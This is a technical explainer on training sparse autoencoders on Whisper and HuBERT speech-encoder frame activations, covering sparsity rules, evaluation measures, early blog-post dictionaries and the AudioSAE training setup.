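# Training sparse autoencoders on frame-level speech encoder activations

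## Speech encoder frames and how a sparse autoencoder is trained on them

A speech encoder is a neural network that converts a sound recording into a sequence of vectors, usually fifty per second of audio. Other networks then use the vectors to transcribe the speech, identify the speaker or answer questions about the recording. Each vector is a list of several hundred numbers, few of which have a recognisable meaning on their own. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the vectors to make them easier to study. It rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to one recognisable thing, such as a vowel, a cough or the start of speech. They first used the method on text language models and later applied it to images and sound.

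Much of the work on speech concerns two encoders, Whisper and HuBERT. Both divide audio into 20-millisecond frames, but they were trained on different data, and only Whisper has a decoder that produces text.

### From sound to frames

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows, each containing 480,000 samples at 16,000 samples a second. It first converts each window into a mel spectrogram by taking a 25-millisecond slice of sound every 10 milliseconds and measuring its energy in 80 frequency bands, spaced roughly as human hearing spaces pitch. Each slice becomes one column, so a window yields 3,000 columns. According to *DiCoW* (2025), a paper that adapts Whisper to recordings with several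 speakers, later versions use 128 bands, and zeros fill up any recording shorter than the window.

The spectrogram then passes through two convolutions, small filters that slide along it, each three columns wide. The second moves two columns at a time, halving the 3,000 columns to 1,500 frames. A stack of transformer layers processes the frames. Each layer takes a running sum for each frame, called the residual stream, computes an update that combines information across frames, and adds the update to the sum. A frame's activation at a given layer is its residual stream vector after that layer. In Whisper small this vector has 768 entries, so each layer produces a table of 1,500 rows and 768 columns for each window.

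A 20-millisecond frame draws on 65 milliseconds of sound even before the first transformer layer, because the two convolutions together span five spectrogram columns. After that layer, the frame may carry information from anywhere in the input window.

Whisper's text decoder uses the encoder's final 1,500 vectors to produce the transcript one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The decoder begins with a few markers for the language and the task. Radford and colleagues also trained it to produce a no-speech marker when nobody talks in a window.

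HuBERT (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) also produces 50 frames a second. Seven convolutions run directly over the audio samples and reduce their number by a factor of 320, and each resulting frame draws on 25 milliseconds of audio. HuBERT has no fixed window, so a ten-second clip gives about 500 frames, where Whisper gives 1,500. Hsu and colleagues trained it on sound alone, without transcripts. They masked spans of ten frames, and the transformer layers had to predict a label for each masked frame from the sound around it. To make the labels for the first round, they sorted simple spectral measurements into 100 clusters with a clustering algorithm. For the second, they sorted activations from the first model's sixth layer into 500 clusters and trained again on those labels. To get transcripts, they added an output layer that scores letters for each frame and trained the network further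 on transcribed speech.

| Model | Transformer layers in the encoder | Numbers per activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper tiny | 4 | 384 |
| Whisper base | 6 | 512 |
| Whisper small | 12 | 768 |
| Whisper medium | 24 | 1,024 |
| Whisper large | 32 | 1,280 |
| HuBERT base | 12 | 768 |
| HuBERT large | 24 | 1,024 |
| HuBERT X-large | 48 | 1,280 |

### The autoencoder

The 768 numbers are hard to interpret directly because the units are polysemantic, meaning that one unit responds to several unrelated things. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026), which trained dictionaries on every encoder layer of Whisper and HuBERT, repeats this usual diagnosis. The common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A plane has room for only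 two perpendicular directions, but it can fit three at 120 degrees to one another, and an observer can still tell which one is on if only one is on at a time. Hundreds of dimensions have room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions. Superposition remains a hypothesis, and the SAE method relies on it. If every activation is a sum of a few overlapping directions, a search for sparse sums should recover those directions.

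The SAE itself consists of two equations:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is one activation with d numbers. The encoder matrix W_enc and the bias b_enc turn it into m feature values, and the activation rule σ sets most of those to zero. The decoder matrix W_dec has one column per feature, called the feature's decoder direction. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active features' decoder directions, each multiplied by its feature value, plus the bias b_dec. The SAE's encoder and decoder are single matrices, separate from Whisper's speech encoder and text decoder. With Whisper small and an expansion factor of 8, d is 768 and m is 6,144, so the two matrices have about 9.4 million weights in total.

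The speech model's weights stay fixed while the SAE trains. Researchers run the model over many hours of audio and store the activations of one layer in a buffer. They then draw random batches from the buffer and adjust the SAE's weights to lower the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², the sum of the squared differences between the d original numbers and their reconstructions. In *AudioSAE*, a batch holds 2,500 activations (50 seconds of audio) and the buffer holds 100 batches. The SAE processes each frame separately, without access to the frames before and after it.

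### Four ways to force sparsity

Squared error alone would not produce a useful dictionary. With eight times as many features as dimensions, the SAE could copy its input while keeping almost all features active, so something has to limit how many are active.

The oldest method adds an L1 penalty on the sum of the feature values, making the loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i, where λ sets the penalty's strength. It has two known defects. Doubling the length of every decoder direction and halving every feature value halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so trainers have to hold the directions at length one. The penalty also shrinks the feature values that remain above zero. If a single feature's direction fits the activation perfectly and its true strength is a, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. With a = 2 and λ = 0.4, the feature value is 1.8 instead of 2,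 so the reconstruction is too weak.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty when they trained autoencoders on the language models GPT-2 small and GPT-4. Their TopK rule keeps the k largest feature values for each input and sets the rest to zero, so the experimenter chooses the number of active features directly. The drawback is that a silent frame gets as many active features as a frame in the middle of a consonant cluster.

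*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes TopK's limit of k features per input by keeping the n × k largest values across a batch of n inputs. Suppose k is 2, one frame has the feature values 5, 4, 3 and 0.2, and another has 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. TopK keeps 5 and 4 in the first frame and 1 and 0.6 in the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest of all eight values, 5, 4, 3 and 1, so the first frame gets three features and the second gets one. On GPT-2 small, some inputs ended up with a single active feature and others with more than 80. The low counts came largely from the token that marks the start of a text, which carries little information, much like silence in audio.

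A rule that depends on the batch is awkward after training, because a frame's active features would change with the other frames in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore average the smallest value kept in each of many batches and use the result as a fixed threshold. For its comparison of features across training runs, *AudioSAE* instead kept the 50 × n largest values over the n frames of a recording, so the features active in one frame depended on the rest of the recording.

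*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses the JumpReLU activation, which gives each feature its own learned threshold θ. Values above θ pass unchanged, and values below it become zero. The training loss penalises the number of active features directly, which avoids the shrinkage caused by L1. Because that number changes in jumps, ordinary gradients don't work, so the method uses an approximate gradient near the threshold. Unlike the two TopK rules, JumpReLU doesn't let one set the number of active features beforehand, so one has to try several penalty strengths and measure how many features each leaves active.

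### The measures, with a small example

In a small example, each activation vector has two numbers and the SAE has three features, with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder matrix holds the same three directions, the biases are zero, and the SAE applies TopK with k = 1 to two frames.

| Frame | Activation | Feature values | Kept | Reconstruction | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
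| 1 | (3, 5) | 3, 5, 5.8 | third feature | (3.48, 4.64) | 0.36 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 2.6 | first feature | (3, 0) | 1.00 |

The normalised reconstruction error is the total squared error divided by the error of a trivial guess, which for Gao and colleagues is always predicting the mean activation. The mean here is (3, 3), and each of the two frames lies at a squared distance of 4 from it, so the normalised error is 1.36 / 8 = 0.17. Explained variance is one minus the normalised error, or 0.83.

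When two papers report different errors, they may be using different denominators. Dividing by the total squared length of the activations, which is 44, would give 0.03 for the same SAE. If the activations are first scaled to length one, as Aparin and colleagues do, the error is already a fraction of the squared length unless it is divided again.

L0, the average number of active features per frame, is 1 in the example. The second feature never fires, so the share of alive features is two thirds. Two frames are far too few to declare a feature dead, and the share depends on how many frames are checked. Gao and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it had not fired for 10 million tokens. The same number of speech frames would be about 56 hours of audio. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their features died. To reduce this, they started training with the encoder matrix equal to the transposed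 decoder matrix, as in the example above, and added a second loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones missed. With both measures, 7% of the features in a dictionary of 16 million were dead.

A feature's frame-level firing rate is the share of frames on which it is active, and its audio-level firing rate is the share of recordings in which it is active at least once. A feature that fires on 15 frames of every 1,500-frame window has a frame-level rate of 1% and an audio-level rate of 100%.

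The standard measure for transcripts is the word error rate (WER), which is the smallest number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions that turn the reference transcript into the model's output, divided by the number of words in the reference. If the reference is "the boat left the harbour before dawn" and the output is "the goat left harbour before the dawn", there is one substitution (goat for boat), one deletion and one insertion, so the WER is 3/7, or 43%. The character error rate (CER) is calculated the same way using characters and suits Chinese, which has no spaces between words.

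Two properties of WER matter when testing a damaged model. First, it has no upper limit, so a text decoder that gets stuck in a loop and adds twenty words to that seven-word sentence scores at least 286%. Xiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) encountered such loops in *Do We Need Distinct Representations for Every Speech Token?* and also reported a WER that caps each recording's errors at its number of words. Second, WER counts harmless differences in spelling and format as errors. Radford and colleagues standardise both texts before counting, which lowered the WER by up to 50 percent on several datasets.

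### Low error and a wrong transcript

The squared-error loss treats errors of a given size alike in every direction, but later layers are more sensitive to errors in some directions than in others. To a first approximation, an error e in an activation changes a later quantity by Je, where the matrix J holds that quantity's sensitivity to each of the activation's d numbers. The SAE is trained to minimise ‖e‖², but the effect on the later quantity depends on ‖Je‖².

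A reconstruction with a lower training loss can still lead to a worse transcript. As an invented example, suppose an activation has two numbers, the first tracking loudness and the second tracking voicing, and the text decoder produces "bat" if the second number is positive and "pat" if it is negative. The true activation is (10, 0.5). One SAE reconstructs it as (9, 0.5), which has a squared error of 1 and keeps the transcript correct. Another reconstructs it as (10, −0.1), which has a squared error of only 0.36 but changes the transcript to "pat".

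Results from language models suggest that squared error is a fair guide to how much an SAE harms the model's predictions within one family of SAEs, but a poor one across families. On Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU at every k they tried, but did less harm to predictions only at k = 16. When Gao and colleagues held L0 fixed and varied only the width, squared error and the harm to predictions moved together along a clean curve.

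The direct check on a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is to run the model with one layer's activations replaced by the SAE's reconstructions. How good the result looks depends on the measure. When Gao and colleagues substituted their largest SAE into GPT-4, it preserved 98.2% of performance on a common score that uses zeroed activations as the baseline, but by their own comparison the model predicted only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. For Whisper the natural measure is transcript accuracy, and *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports word error rate for English and character error rate for Chinese with an SAE in place. HuBERT in its original form produces no transcript to check.

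### How frames differ from text tokens

Most methods for training SAEs were developed on text, where each activation belongs to one token from a fixed vocabulary. Speech has no fixed set of units, as Hsu and colleagues point out, and the boundaries between its sounds are unknown in advance. A frame is a slice of time whose boundaries don't depend on what is being said.

A frame usually covers only a small part of a speech sound. *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026* (2026) lists 216,284 phones (individual speech sounds) in the 5.38 hours of TIMIT, a corpus of read English, and 703,336 in the 17.12 hours of Buckeye, a corpus of conversation. Both average about 90 milliseconds per phone, or four to five 20-millisecond frames. The sounds themselves are slightly shorter on average, because the hours include some silence. *SpeechFormer* (2022) gives ranges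 of 50 to 200 milliseconds for phonemes and 250 to 1,000 milliseconds for words, so a single word may span about 12 to 50 frames.

Neighbouring frames are therefore much alike. In *Token Merging for Multilingual Speech Recognition*, Holyoak (2026) averaged similar adjacent frames inside Whisper medium's encoder, reducing the number of frames by 40%. The average word error rate rose by 0.10 percentage points across four well-resourced languages and fell by 0.21 across twelve others. Some of this redundancy probably comes from padding, since Whisper pads every clip to 30 seconds and the procedure merges the most similar pairs first. Xiang and colleagues found even greater redundancy in Qwen2-Audio, a language model that takes speech as input. Merging near its top layer cut the sequence to 5% of its length with no loss of accuracy on read English. The same merging around layers 5 and 20 sharply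 increased errors, so redundancy depends on the layer.

*Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) reports that a frame's vector contains information about the previous and next phones as well as the current one, and that the relative strength of each shifts at the phone boundaries that human annotators marked in TIMIT. Two frames of the same vowel can therefore differ depending on the neighboring consonants.

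Many of the SAE's training examples are near-copies because consecutive frames are so similar. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that BatchTopK training implicitly assumes that feature values are independent across inputs. Consecutive frames break that assumption, and no term in the loss favours a feature that stays on for the length of a phoneme. Shuffling the buffer spreads the near-copies over different batches but does not add variety. A feature that marks one vowel may also fire on four or five frames in a row, so the number of active frames overstates the number of separate occurrences.

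Finally, a large share of frames contain no speech, because recordings begin and end with silence and speakers pause. *Dynamic Behaviour of Connectionist Speech Recognition with Strong Latency Constraints* (2024) reports that a corpus of Swedish telephone speech had so much more silence than any class of speech sound that the researchers removed some of it before training their recogniser. Whisper also adds padding frames, which for a short clip can outnumber the frames that contain any sound. An SAE trains on the padding too unless the experimenter removes it.

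## Whisper tiny to large-v3: the first informal dictionaries

In 2023 and 2024 a few people trained SAEs on Whisper and described the results in blog posts. They wanted to know whether anything inside the encoder was recognisable by ear, and they judged their dictionaries mostly by listening.

### Phonemes in Whisper tiny

In *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* (2023), Ellena Reid studied Whisper tiny, whose encoder has four layers. She did the work at SERI MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, and believed it was the first attempt to interpret a model that combines audio and text. She examined the third and fourth layers, which Whisper's code calls blocks 2 and 3 because it numbers them from zero.

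Reid began with the neurons in block 2's MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each frame separately. The MLP expands the frame's vector to four times its length, applies a fixed function called GELU to each number, and shrinks the vector back. In Whisper tiny, the 384 numbers become 1,536, and each of those is a neuron. She ran 10,000 two-second clips through the model, picked the clips on which a neuron had its highest values, and turned up the volume around the peak frame to hear what had activated the neuron. She could label 40 of the first 50 neurons. Most of the labels were speech sounds such as "m", "w" or "th", and a few were noise or a microphone switching on.

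She also trained SAEs on the residual stream at blocks 2 and 3 and listened to their features in the same way. Her examples are "r", "n" and "p" from block 3, and "an/in/on", the vowel in "time" and "l" from block 2. Five of these six features have index numbers of 6 or lower, so she probably didn't have to search far. She doesn't report the dictionary sizes or what share of the features she could interpret.

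Her results on neurons are a reason to be cautious about those examples. A neuron seemed to respond to one phoneme when she played only its strongest clips. When she also played clips with middling activations, she found that neuron 1 responded to "sh", "ch" and "j", and neuron 3 to both a hard "c" and a "g". She describes this test only for neurons, so we can't tell from her post whether the SAE features were any purer.

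Some of her other experiments bear on whether it makes sense to study single frames. She took the encoder's final output for a talk show clip and replaced the first 50 frames, one second of audio, with the frames Whisper produces for pure padding. The transcript lost its first two words and was otherwise unchanged. Replacing half a second in the middle removed the two words spoken there. Any frame may draw on the whole window, but information about a word apparently stays close to when it was spoken.

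However, the frames do depend on their neighbours. When Reid let each frame attend to only 75 frames on either side (1.5 seconds), the transcript lost its opening words and garbled a later phrase. With 10 frames on either side, the transcript was empty. These results also come from a single clip. Reid posted the same text on the forum LessWrong (EllenaR, 2023), where she told commenters that about four of the six attention heads in each layer, the parallel units that move information between frames, work locally. One or two heads per layer move most of the information between distant frames. She also reported finding nothing "listenable" in blocks 0 and 1, and guessed that they respond to frequency patterns that people don't hear as distinct sounds.

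### A last-layer dictionary that was barely sparse

Another LessWrong author tried to find properties of the speaker in Whisper tiny. The work dates from September 2024 at the earliest, because the author credits some of the help to ChatGPT o1, which OpenAI first released that month. The author trained an SAE with 1,152 features, three times the layer's dimension, on the last encoder layer. Training used an L1 penalty and 50 passes over 100,000 examples from LibriSpeech, a corpus of English audiobook recordings.

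The author then ran recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection through the SAE and looked for features that differed between male and female speakers. A classifier trained on the top few features identified almost none of the female speakers. For accent, the author compared 25 recordings from each of five groups and found a few features whose values differed between groups, but considered the sample too small to train a classifier. With over a thousand features and only 125 recordings, some differences would turn up by chance.

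The failure on gender is weak evidence about Whisper, because this SAE was hardly sparse. The author reports that 48% of the feature values were zero, which leaves about 600 active features per frame, more than the 384 numbers the SAE had to reconstruct. At that density, training does little to push an SAE to give a property its own feature. The classifier may also have learned to guess the more common class, as classifiers often do with unbalanced data.

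### From neurons to the residual stream

In November 2024, Konstantine Sadov built on Reid's work in *Feature Discovery in Audio Models* as a member of Mozilla Builders, a programme for independent developers. He released his code as *FREUD*, a toolkit for training SAEs on Whisper and browsing their features. Its viewer shows spectrograms of the recordings that most strongly activate a feature or neuron, with that activity marked on top.

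Sadov first confirmed Reid's labels for the neurons of block 2, then looked at their negative values. He argued that if a neuron measured the presence of "m" along a line, strongly negative values should mark its absence. Instead, the most negative values of the "m" neuron also fell on "m" sounds. Neuron 1, which responds to "j" and similar sounds, had dips of −0.15 to −0.17 just before and after its peaks. Sadov took this as evidence that the neurons don't encode sounds linearly.

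The GELU curve offers a simpler explanation for the dips. GELU returns almost zero for a strongly negative input, falls to a minimum of about −0.17 for an input near −0.75, and then rises. If a neuron's input climbs from −3 to a high peak and drops back, its output passes through this minimum on both sides of the peak. The dips would then be a by-product of the curve, and an output of −0.17 would mean a weak response rather than a strong opposite one.

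Sadov also left the neurons because the MLP is only one part of a layer, whereas the residual stream also contains what the attention heads write. But there is no reason to expect individual entries in the stream to mean anything, because every layer reads from it and writes to it through matrices. If one rotated the stream and adjusted those matrices to match, Whisper would produce the same transcripts from different numbers. The MLP neurons can't be rotated this way without changing the output, because GELU acts on each one separately. When Sadov looked at single entries of block 2's residual stream, he found odd patterns, such as one entry that swung between high and low every 0.7 seconds, but no recognisable sounds. An SAE avoids the problem because it can learn directions that don't line up with any single entry.

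### Two hundred features for Whisper tiny

Sadov trained his first SAE on the residual stream of block 2, using Reid's design with an L1 penalty. It had only 200 features, about half the activation's dimension. Feature 85 responded to "m" and feature 166 to "i", but feature 101 responded to both "ch" and "sh". Sadov found that features tended to combine similar phonemes, and he suspected the dictionary was too small. If the superposition hypothesis is right, a dictionary of 200 has to merge some of the layer's features.

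One feature responded to the boundaries between words, even where the speaker left no silence. Another, feature 30, responded to "th", and Sadov used it to test whether a feature affects the transcript. In one recording he set its multiplier to −1 and ran Whisper on the altered activations, and "th" disappeared from the transcript in several places. This is better evidence than a list of clips that strongly activate the feature, because it shows that the text decoder uses the feature's direction, though not that the feature responds only to "th".

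### The auxiliary loss, step by step

Sadov then trained a TopK dictionary on the same block. It followed an implementation by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and included the auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues developed against dead features. A feature that never makes it into the top k contributes nothing to the reconstruction. Small changes to its weights therefore don't change the error, and training has no signal with which to improve it. The auxiliary loss supplies one in five steps:

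1. During training, count how long each feature has gone without firing, and mark it as dead after a set period.
2. Reconstruct the activation as usual and compute the error e = x − x̂.
3. Among the dead features only, keep those with the largest values for this activation. Gao and colleagues typically kept 512.
4. Decode the kept values in the usual way to get ê, an estimate of the error.
5. Add ‖e − ê‖² to the training loss with a small weight, typically 1/32.

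Suppose k is 2 and the activation is (4, 3, 1). Two live features, with directions along the first and second axes, reconstruct (4, 3, 0), so the error is (0, 0, 1). A dead feature has the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) and a value of 0.5, too small to reach the top two. Its estimate of the error is (0.3, 0, 0.4), so the auxiliary loss is 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45. After weighting, that adds only 0.014 to the main loss of 1, but it gives the dead feature a gradient that raises its value and turns its direction towards the third axis, which the live features don't cover. If training continues this way, the feature can reach the top two on frames where the third number is large.

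Step 5 should treat the error as a fixed target. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes this explicit by blocking gradients through the error. Otherwise the live features could lower the auxiliary loss by making errors that are easy for the dead ones to reconstruct. The auxiliary loss added only about 10% more compute in the runs of Gao and colleagues, because the SAE has already computed every feature's value for the main loss.

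The method uses the same decoder weights for both losses, so a revived feature can contribute to the normal reconstruction without separate training. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) extends the method to dictionaries that span several layers by selecting dead features from all the layers together.

### Why many features stayed dead

Sadov found many dead features in his TopK dictionary, despite the auxiliary loss, when he typed random index numbers into the viewer. The live ones he found included features for "w", "m", "r" and "a", one for "p" and "b" together, and one for microphone or mouth noise. He doesn't report how many features were dead or trace the cause.

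Later work on other data suggests two possible reasons. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that the auxiliary loss reaches only features that already meet the definition of dead, so it doesn't help those that fire very rarely. The paper adds a similar loss for these features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, also found rarely firing features. Its BatchTopK dictionaries had more dead features when L0 was as low as 15, even with the auxiliary loss. These features still fired occasionally, but far less often than the definition of dead would suggest, which the paper attributes to training that had settled into a poor solution.

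Sadov's check can't distinguish a dead feature from a very rare one, since both look empty in a viewer that searches a limited number of recordings. They call for different remedies because a rare feature may be a useful detector of an unusual sound, while a dead one wastes space in the dictionary.

### L1 against TopK

In Sadov's experience, L1 dictionaries tended to have lower reconstruction error than TopK dictionaries, while TopK training was more stable. By contrast, Gao and colleagues found that on GPT-2 small, TopK reconstructs better than L1 at the same number of active features, and that its advantage grows with dictionary width.

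The two findings may not conflict. Sadov doesn't report L0 for the dictionaries he compares, and an L1 dictionary that leaves more features active will usually reconstruct better for that reason alone. His TopK dictionary also lost part of its width to dead features. Without matching L0 and counting live features, one can't tell whether L1 or TopK suits Whisper better.

Sadov's evidence on stability comes from one experiment, on the sound recordings described below. Every L1 run ended in NaNs, while the TopK runs finished. NaN, short for "not a number", is the result of an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero. It spreads through every later calculation and ruins the weights. Sadov doesn't identify the cause. The size of the activations alone can't explain the failures, because an L1 run on another large Whisper model, also with 1,280 numbers per activation, produced a usable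 dictionary. Gao and colleagues found that the auxiliary loss occasionally produced NaNs in very large TopK runs too, and they set it to zero whenever that happened.

### Commas, sirens and laughter in the large models

Sadov trained that dictionary on activations from block 16 of Whisper large-v3's 32 layers, using 10,000 recordings. Its phonetic features included one for "s" and one for "t" and "d", and another feature represented the word "you". Other features were tied to position and silence, including noise at the start of a recording, silence before speech and the start of speech after a pause. How common such features become depends partly on how many silent and padded frames are in the training data.

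Feature 7744 fired in the gaps between words where a writer would put a comma. When Sadov multiplied its value by 100 in one recording, the transcript filled with commas. A factor of 100 is far outside the normal range, so the test shows that the direction can produce commas but not how much Whisper relies on it in ordinary speech. *FREUD* also lists a single MLP neuron in Whisper tiny that fires before pauses of this kind, so the concept is not unique to the large model.

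For background sounds, Sadov built on a 2023 finding by Gong and colleagues that a large Whisper model preserves information about noise deep into its encoder, although noise never appears in the transcript. He trained a TopK dictionary on AudioSet, a large collection of labelled sound clips, and searched for features in ESC-50, a smaller set of environmental sounds. The configuration files in *FREUD* show that this run used large-v1, not large-v3. He found features for keyboard clacking, laughter, and bird and insect calls. Several features covered similar sounds from different sources, such as sirens and the cries of animals and infants.

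The contrast with the phonetic features of large-v3 suggests that the training audio shapes the dictionary. But Sadov also changed the Whisper version and the sparsity rule, so we can't tell from his two runs how much each change contributed. Anyone repeating the AudioSet run has to correct the published training command, which points to the configuration for Whisper tiny.

The sizes marked "at least" in the following table come from the highest feature number that each author mentions.

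| Dictionary | Model and block | Sparsity rule | Features | Training audio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reid | tiny, 2 and 3 | L1 | at least 132 (block 3) | not reported |
| LessWrong analysis | tiny, 3 | L1 | 1,152 | LibriSpeech |
| Sadov | tiny, 2 | L1 | 200 | LibriSpeech |
| Sadov | tiny, 2 | TopK | at least 5,156 | LibriSpeech |
| Sadov | large-v3, 16 | L1 | at least 36,619 | LibriSpeech |
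| Sadov | large-v1, 16 | TopK | at least 17,968 | AudioSet |

### Hand-picked features

Sadov describes eight features from a large-v3 dictionary of more than 36,000. He usually found them by uploading a clip, noting which features were strongest and checking whether they responded to the same sound elsewhere. He sensibly recommends this as a more productive way to find interesting features than browsing at random. But this method doesn't show what share of the dictionary is interpretable, because it leaves out features that respond to nothing recognisable.

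Labels made by ear also vary with the listener. Reid labelled neuron 38 of block 2 as a microphone turning on, while Sadov thought it might mark the start of an exclamation. Neither had a second listener label the same clips, and Reid acknowledges that relying on examples from one dataset may bias the labels towards it.

Sadov says he did not search training settings exhaustively and that other settings would probably give clearer features and fewer dead ones. He describes the substitution test but reports no word error rate from it. His edited transcripts show that particular directions affect the decoder's output, but not how much of the speech survives reconstruction without edits. The 2026 paper on Whisper's hallucinations later measured this.

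Earlier work had trained SAEs on scattered layers. *AudioSAE* trained them on every encoder layer and varied width and sparsity systematically. Aparin and colleagues also trained with different random seeds and found that more than half of the features recurred, so the recognisable sounds that Reid and Sadov heard are unlikely to be accidents of single runs. But an individual feature, such as the comma feature in Sadov's large-v3 dictionary, might not reappear if the dictionary were retrained.

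## AudioSAE: choosing width and sparsity, and counting dead features

*AudioSAE*, which Aparin and colleagues presented at EACL in March 2026, compares two widths and five sparsity levels, then uses one setting for every layer. The researchers released the trained dictionaries and the code for running them, but not the training code. Repeating the work therefore requires rebuilding the training from the paper, which gives most of the settings but omits some details relevant to dead features.

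### Five encoders, one setting

AudioSAE covers HuBERT base, HuBERT large, Whisper small and Whisper large-v3-turbo, a faster version of large-v3 with a smaller text decoder. Aparin and colleagues also released dictionaries for Whisper large-v3, bringing the total to 112. All of them have an expansion factor of 8 and k = 50.

| Encoder | Layers, each with its own dictionary | Numbers per activation | Features | Share active per frame |
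| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HuBERT base | 12 | 768 | 6,144 | 0.81% |
| HuBERT large | 24 | 1,024 | 8,192 | 0.61% |
| Whisper small | 12 | 768 | 6,144 | 0.81% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 32 | 1,280 | 10,240 | 0.49% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 32 | 1,280 | 10,240 | 0.49% |

Using the same k everywhere makes the task harder for the larger encoders, because 50 active features have to reconstruct 1,280 dimensions instead of 768. This alone could explain a higher reconstruction error on Whisper large-v3 than on Whisper small. Aparin and colleagues analyze only HuBERT base and Whisper small in detail, citing limited computing power.

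### A corpus weighted away from speech

The training audio comes from fourteen public collections, which Aparin and colleagues sort into speech, music and other sounds. Speech makes up over 90% of the hours, mostly because one collection, LibriHeavy, has 50,000 hours of it. An SAE given the audio in these proportions would be trained almost entirely on speech, so each collection gets a weight that raises or lowers its share of the training data.

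The sampler picks a collection with probability proportional to its weight times its number of recordings, then adds the activations from a random recording in that collection to the buffer. Longer recordings add more activations, so a collection's share of the activations is proportional to its weight times its total hours. LibriHeavy has a weight of 0.1, so it counts as 5,000 hours. MTG-Jamendo, a music collection of 3,777 hours, has a weight of 2 and counts as 7,554. The weighted total over all fourteen collections is about 16,300 hours.

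| Kind of audio | Hours available | Share of hours | Share after weighting | Hours in one training run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speech | 51,029 | 91% | 39% | about 1,070 |
| Music | 3,777 | 7% | 46% | about 1,290 |
| Other sounds | 977 | 2% | 15% | about 420 |

These shares match the paper's rounded figures of 40%, 45% and 15%. They assume that each recording contributes frames in proportion to its length. For Whisper, this holds only if the buffer excludes padding frames. Otherwise, a three-second sneeze would contribute as many frames as 30 seconds of speech.

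Aparin and colleagues gave three collections of noises and sound events (MUSAN, FSD50K and Nonspeech7k) a high weight of 5 to push the SAEs towards non-speech features. This raises their share from 0.6% of the hours to about 11% of the activations. MTG-Jamendo and LibriHeavy together still supply 77%.

The speech is also less varied than the list of collections suggests, because 95% of it comes from LibriSpeech and LibriHeavy, which are both audiobook readings. Four smaller collections, most of them with acted or emotional speech, make up only 2% of all activations, or about 56 hours. A dictionary trained on this mixture therefore gets few examples from which to learn features for shouting or sobbing.

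One training run covers about a sixth of the weighted total, so a collection with a weight of 1 contributes 17% of its hours. ESD, a small set of emotional speech, has the highest weight (6) and is used about once. With so little repetition, an SAE is very unlikely to memorise particular recordings.

Training also mixes noise into recordings with a probability of 5% and music with a probability of 2.5%, so at most 7.5% of recordings change. The signal-to-noise ratio is spread evenly between 0 decibels, where the added sound is as powerful as the original, and 20 decibels, where it has a hundredth of the power. IEMOCAP (emotional speech) and ESC-50 (environmental sounds) are used only for testing.

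Sadov's two large dictionaries suggested that the training audio shapes which features appear. *AudioSAE* doesn't test this, because every run uses the same mixture.

### From recordings to shuffled batches

A run uses 500 million activations. Storing them at four bytes per number would take 1.5 terabytes for one layer of Whisper small and about 18 terabytes for all twelve. Aparin and colleagues instead compute the activations while the SAEs train, and keep only a buffer of 250,000 frames (100 batches of 2,500). The buffer holds 83 minutes of audio and takes less than a gigabyte per layer.

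Some GPUs run the speech model and refill the buffer in the background, while the SAEs draw random batches from the frames they haven't used yet. One pass through the speech model yields the activations of all its layers, so the SAEs for all layers train at the same time on identical audio. Differences between their dictionaries therefore can't come from different training recordings. The setup ran on eight NVIDIA V100s.

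Drawing frames at random from the buffer matters for audio because one recording can fill several batches. A four-minute song yields 12,000 frames, enough for almost five batches if the frames stayed in order. Each update reduces the error on the current batch, so those batches would pull the dictionary towards one band's instruments, and the next recording would pull it somewhere else. They would also contain far fewer distinct examples than their size suggests, because consecutive frames are near-copies of each other. With a random draw from a full buffer, the song supplies about 120 of the 2,500 frames in each batch, and the rest come from other recordings.

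BatchTopK is another reason to shuffle frames, because it can keep fewer features for quiet frames and more for busy ones only if a batch contains both. In a batch taken from a single pause, it would still keep an average of 50 features per frame to describe near-silence. Shuffling also makes the smallest activation kept vary less between batches, which matters because a fixed threshold replaces BatchTopK after training.

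### The training loop

For a 768-dimensional layer at the chosen setting, the loop has five steps:

1. Scale each of the 2,500 activations in the batch to length one.
2. Compute all 6,144 feature values for each frame, about 15.4 million in total, and keep the 125,000 largest (50 × 2,500). Set the others to zero.
3. Reconstruct the scaled activations from the values kept and compute the squared error. Add nothing else to the loss.
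4. Update the weights with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight to its recent gradients. Its two averaging constants are 0.9 and 0.999, and the learning rate is 2 × 10⁻⁴.
5. Repeat for 200,000 steps. Hold the learning rate constant for the first 160,000, then lower it in a straight line to zero over the last 40,000.

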